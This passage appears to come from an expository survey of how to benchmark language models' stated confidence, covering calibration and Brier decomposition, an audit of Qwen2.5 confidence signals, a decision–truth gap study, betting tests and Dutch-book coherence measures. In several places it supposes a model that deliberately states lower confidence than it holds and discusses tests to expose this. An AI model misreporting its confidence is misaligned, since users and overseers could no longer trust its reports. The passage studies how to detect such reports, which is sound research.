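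Scoring against an answer key measures accuracy, not honesty, so the model that misstates its credence scores better. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They contrast a decision maker who holds miscalibrated beliefs "in good faith" with a language model, whose stated probabilities can differ from what governs its decisions, perhaps because fine-tuning has distorted them.

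Correctness still has practical advantages as a benchmark, because the right answer to a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" doesn't depend on the prompt, the temperature or any theory of belief. But a single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show that a report of 70% confidence was inaccurate. Researchers have to check many reports together, and the result depends on which questions they include.

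### Reliability and resolution

A model can also be well calibrated without helping users pick out its wrong answers. If it is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence after every answer, its calibration error is zero.

The Brier score, which is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, takes this into account. Suppose $n_k$ of $n$ answers share the confidence $c_k$ and have accuracy $a_k$, and $\bar a$ is the accuracy over all the answers. Then

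$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability measures much the same thing as ECE, and a lower value is better. Resolution is high when answers with different confidence levels differ a lot in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

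For the model that always states 60%, the reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so its Brier score is 0.24. Suppose it instead states 90% for half of its answers, of which 80% are right, and 50% for the other half, of which 40% are right. Its reports are now less well calibrated, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.10, but they are more useful, and its Brier score improves to 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.21.

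### An audit of three confidence signals

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (October 2026) applies this split to stated confidence, probe scores and the agreement among ten sampled answers. In this pre-registered audit, the researchers fixed their hypotheses and pass marks before running the tests. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six levels of task, three factual and three mathematical, using 500 questions for each of the 30 combinations of model and task.

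The researchers asked for stated confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. They had predicted rank correlations of at least 0.60 between the formats. The correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and choices, and −0.069 between numbers and choices.

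Some of this is because the numbers varied little, with 13,121 of the 15,000 at 90 or higher. That doesn't explain why the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had given a number that high. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average, so passing makes sense only when $p$ is below two thirds. At 90%, answering would earn an average of 0.7 points. Either the number or the choice didn't reflect the model's confidence, or its confidence changed with the format.

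All three signals were available for 842 test questions, which came from 10 of the 30 combinations:

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Sampling agreement had the worst ECE but twice the resolution of stated confidence, which gave it the best Brier score. The models were right on 28% of these questions, so always stating 28% would have given a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence looks well calibrated mostly because it stays near the average accuracy. The researchers had adjusted it to fit accuracy separately for each model and task, and in nine of the ten combinations the adjusted values never exceeded 50%.

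That adjustment may also account for much of stated confidence's resolution of 0.032. Tasks differ in difficulty, so a signal that gave only a model's average accuracy on each task would have some resolution. Within a single task, sampling agreement could therefore have more than twice the resolution of stated confidence.

The probes predicted, before a model answered, whether its samples would disagree more than usual. They became informative on average about 7% of the way through the layers on factual questions, compared with 28% for mathematics. But the researchers also trained a classifier only on weighted counts of the words in each question. At the layer where the probe became informative, this classifier did at least as well as the probe in nine of 11 factual combinations and in 12 of all 24 that they could analyse. For the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on obscure facts,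 the word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.788 and the probe had 0.697 at that layer. The probe reached 0.863 at its best layer, so later layers do improve on the word counts, although the researchers only included combinations in which at least one layer did so.

Most of the hypotheses were not supported. Two failed outright: that stated confidence would be stable across formats, and that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated signal and stated confidence the worst. The researchers found no support for the idea that disagreements between signals fall into types that recur across models and tasks. They couldn't compare the base model with its instruction-tuned version, because the base model used essentially two of the five labels. The results partly supported the prediction about layers, but the clearer result comes from a follow-up they designed after seeing the first results.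 All five models are small and belong to one family, so other models may well behave differently.

### Sampling agreement and token probability

Sampling agreement did best in the audit, but it isn't independent of token probability. At a temperature of 1, the expected share of samples that express a given answer equals that answer's meaning-level probability, so sampling can estimate that probability without listing every wording.

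The estimate is rough when there are few samples. If an answer has a meaning-level probability of $P$, its share of $N$ samples has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{P(1-P)/N}$, which is 0.14 for $P = 0.7$ and $N = 10$. Even if a model stated exactly 70%, chance could easily leave only five or six of ten samples in agreement, which would make the model look overconfident by 10 or 20 points. Temperature also changes the shares. The audit sampled at 0.8, which would turn a 60/40 split between two one-token answers into 62/38.

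Sampling avoids the problems with wording, tokenization and length. It also suits reasoning models, because each sample can follow a different line of reasoning. But like semantic entropy, sampling agreement depends on the prompt and can't reveal a misconception that the model repeats every time. Similar results from token probability and sampling agreement also aren't independent confirmation of each other.

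### Whether a model stands by its answer

A model's later choices are separate from the probability distribution over its original answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a study published in June 2026 by Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, uses these choices in a two-stage test. In the first stage, a model answers a question and then, in a separate prompt, rates how likely its answer is to be correct. Neither prompt mentions a later decision. In the second stage, the model sees the question and its answer again and either commits to the answer, which a fictitious user will then see, or replies "I don't know".

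Kumaran computed how well each confidence signal predicted both the choice and the facts, and defined the difference as the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

Four models that answered without reasoning took two sets of multiple-choice questions. Token confidence here is the probability of the chosen option, with a temperature fitted on other questions. The ranges over the eight combinations were:

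| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Decision–truth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to 0.14 |
| Confidence on a ten-level verbal scale | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.26 |
| Confidence as a number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.25 |

Stated confidence predicted whether an answer was right only moderately well, and it was clearly better at predicting whether the model would stand by the answer. Token confidence predicted both about equally well in most cases. With reasoning models, stated confidence again predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than whether the answer was right in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median gap of 0.16.

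The gap can be positive even when stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model states 90% for half of its answers and 60% for the rest, is perfectly calibrated, and abstains whenever it states 60%. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because 60% of the low-confidence answers are right and 10% of the high-confidence answers are wrong. The gap is therefore 0.30.

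Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict and tested whether the remainder predicted abstention or correctness. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of the evidence for an answer, the remainder should predict neither. For the verbal scale, it still predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. When Kumaran instead removed the part of token confidence that stated confidence could predict, the remainder predicted both, with median AUROCs of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention.

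Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is better understood as a sign of readiness to commit than as a noisy estimate of correctness. But the sincerely overconfident model could produce the same results. Its estimates of whether its answers are right contain errors. If those estimates shape both its stated confidence and its choices, the same errors will appear in both, and they will be unrelated to whether the answers are actually right. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate need not be well calibrated to count as confidence. The study is strong evidence that stated confidence is connected to what the model does, but weaker evidence that something other than an estimate of correctness explains the connection.

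The prompts could explain part of the connection between the model's confidence ratings and its decisions. Both prompts open by telling the model that it will see a question and an answer it gave earlier, while token confidence comes from the prompt that produced the answer. Campbell and Fiske warned that two measurements that share a method tend to agree. The standard decision prompt also urges caution and says that some questions have no correct option, although the results were similar without that warning. In Gemma 4, activations recorded just after the answer, before the model had seen the decision prompt, predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, so the wording of that prompt can't be the whole explanation.

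The multiple-choice format also helps token confidence. The non-reasoning models answered with a single digit, so probability wasn't split among different wordings or lowered by the length of the answer. Only one model, the reasoning model Gemini 3 Flash, had a token measure for free-form questions, and it needed a different formula. In reasoning models, token confidence lost its advantage, and stated confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of seven combinations. It isn't known whether the probability of a freely worded answer would predict correctness and commitment as well as the probability of a single digit does.

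### Bets

A bet can measure the size of a credence, which a plain choice between committing and abstaining can't. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim should pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the claim is true. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) makes the same point using odds, saying that a rational person with a degree of belief of 0.6 will risk 6 euros to win 4. For a behaviourist about credence, having a credence consists only in making such choices consistently.

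Bets could also expose a model that writes "60%" when its credence is 0.9. If it buys tickets for 80 cents that pay a dollar when its answer is correct, its purchases contradict its reports. A sincerely overconfident model would buy the same tickets and lose money on average, but its reports would still match its credence.

This works only if the model tries to win. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), language models staked fictional coins on whether other models would answer questions correctly. Larger bets were right more often, about 99% of the time for bets of at least 40,000 coins and about 74% for bets under 1,000. But there is no evidence that the models were trying to win coins. A stake is also a number that a model writes on request, and like a stated percentage, it could reflect how difficult the question appears.

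Yamin and colleagues use a test that assumes nothing about the model's goals. They collect reports and decisions about the same medical cases in separate prompts, and test whether the decisions reveal anything about the patient that the reports left out. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and orders a test for half of them. If 40 of the patients it chose to test have the disease, compared with 20 of the others, its decisions contained information that its reports didn't. For the strongest models, they found that such discrepancies were real but small in practical terms. Because the test assumes nothing about goals, it can miss a uniform distortion. A model that always reported 60% when its credence was 90%, and 50% when its credence was 70%, would pass because its reports would still separate the two cases.

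*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* instead tells the model what is at stake. One prompt offers a bet that wins 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. Another tells the model to act if the probability is above 33%, and a third describes a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Someone who maximizes expected points should act in the same cases under all three. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was a bet, while the strongest models were largely consistent.

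For the best models, a single stated probability also had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the model's other replies, although the researchers didn't test token probability. They found that for two models, about half of the variation in the probabilities stated for the same case depended on the reasoning the model had already written. A choice made after different reasoning may therefore reflect a different belief from the one the model stated.

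### Dutch books

Researchers can also use betting prices to check a model's probabilities against each other. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its denial 0.5, a bettor can use those probabilities as prices and sell a ticket on each, paying $1 if correct, for $1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor is guaranteed a profit of 20 cents. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is a Dutch book, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them.

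Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned this into a measure. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$, $b_i$ the stake on it, and $M_{ij}$ equal to 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. Incoherence is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee with a total stake of one unit:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

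In one of the paper's examples, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to a stock's return falling in two neighbouring ranges, and 0.8167 to its falling in either, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. Buying bets on the two ranges and selling a bet on the combined range, with a third of a unit on each, earns about 0.011 for certain. The measure is both this guaranteed profit and the distance by which at least one of the probabilities must move to make the whole set coherent.

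Fifteen models answered questions about 14 events for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with every question in a separate session. Average incoherence was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so making Mistral's forecasts coherent would typically require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

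Adding an irrelevant note to the prompt sometimes made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts ten or more times less coherent. Even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% increased incoherence significantly. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence. The model can evidently make its forecasts consistent when it answers the questions together, but it doesn't draw them from one fixed set of probabilities when asked separately.

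Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, ran similar tests on token probabilities rather than stated probabilities, using the first-token probabilities of "yes" and "no" or "true" and "false" in four small models. Within one question format, the typical incoherence was at most 0.024. It was much higher between a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question about the same claim. The two token probabilities differed by more than 50 percentage points (a guaranteed profit above 0.25) for 13% of claims in Qwen2.5-7B and 25% in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Dragonevskiy made this comparison after his planned test found little incoherence, and the change of language may account for some of the increase. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfectly coherent about capitals but very incoherent about which of two mountains is higher.

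Dragonevskiy also gives a reason to expect this from models that learn to predict text. Suppose half of all writers assert a claim and half deny it, and a writer's style indicates which half they belong to. The best prediction might then give the claim a probability of 0.7 in one style and 0.3 in the other. Both probabilities are correct as predictions about text, but a bettor who buys at 0.3 and sells at 0.7 gains 0.4 whether or not the claim is true. So log loss can reward token probabilities that vary with features of the prompt unrelated to the facts.

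*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses three coherence tests and treats as most basic the test of whether a model gives an event the same probability however it is described. If the probability changes with the wording, it attaches to descriptions rather than events, and the rules of probability can't be applied. The other two tests check that a broader event gets at least as high a probability as any narrower event it contains, and that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to one.

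A model can pass coherence tests without being accurate or honest. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is coherent, and that coherent replies may not correspond to a model's "true" beliefs. Dragonevskiy's larger Qwen models had low incoherence, but their token probabilities were near 0 or 1 on almost everything. When he trained a small model against a bettor without also training it on the truth of the claims in the bets, some runs became coherent by giving every claim a probability of 0.5. A model that consistently understates its confidence could also pass. Incoherence is more informative than coherence because it shows that the numbers can't all be the credences of one rational believer.

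### Matching the benchmark to the report

"I'm 90% confident" can be a forecast of what the model would answer if asked again, an estimate of the chance that the answer is right, or a sign that the model is ready to act on it. These need different benchmarks:

| Meaning of the report | Suitable benchmark |
|---|---|
| "I would give this answer nine times out of ten" | The share of repeated samples with the same meaning, drawn from the same prompt |
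| "This answer has a 90% chance of being right" | Accuracy over many such reports, to decide whether to rely on them; bets or decisions with known stakes, to test sincerity |
| "I would stand by this answer" | The model's later choice to commit or abstain |

Token probability is a suitable benchmark for a model's forecast of its own output. If the answer is a single option letter, token probability gives the exact chance of that output without any sampling. If the answer can be worded in many ways, the benchmark has to be the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning. P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct, is closer to an estimate of correctness, but it is itself a kind of report.

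In the lottery example, a model that names Claire 95% of the time should give a 95% chance that it will answer "Claire" but a 25% chance that this answer is right. Whether it should commit to the answer depends on the stakes. If a right answer earned 9 points and a wrong one lost 1, answering would be worthwhile at any confidence above 10%, whereas the audit's scoring would require 67%. Kumaran asks the model how likely its answer is to be correct, so it should reply 25%, however certain it was to say "Claire".
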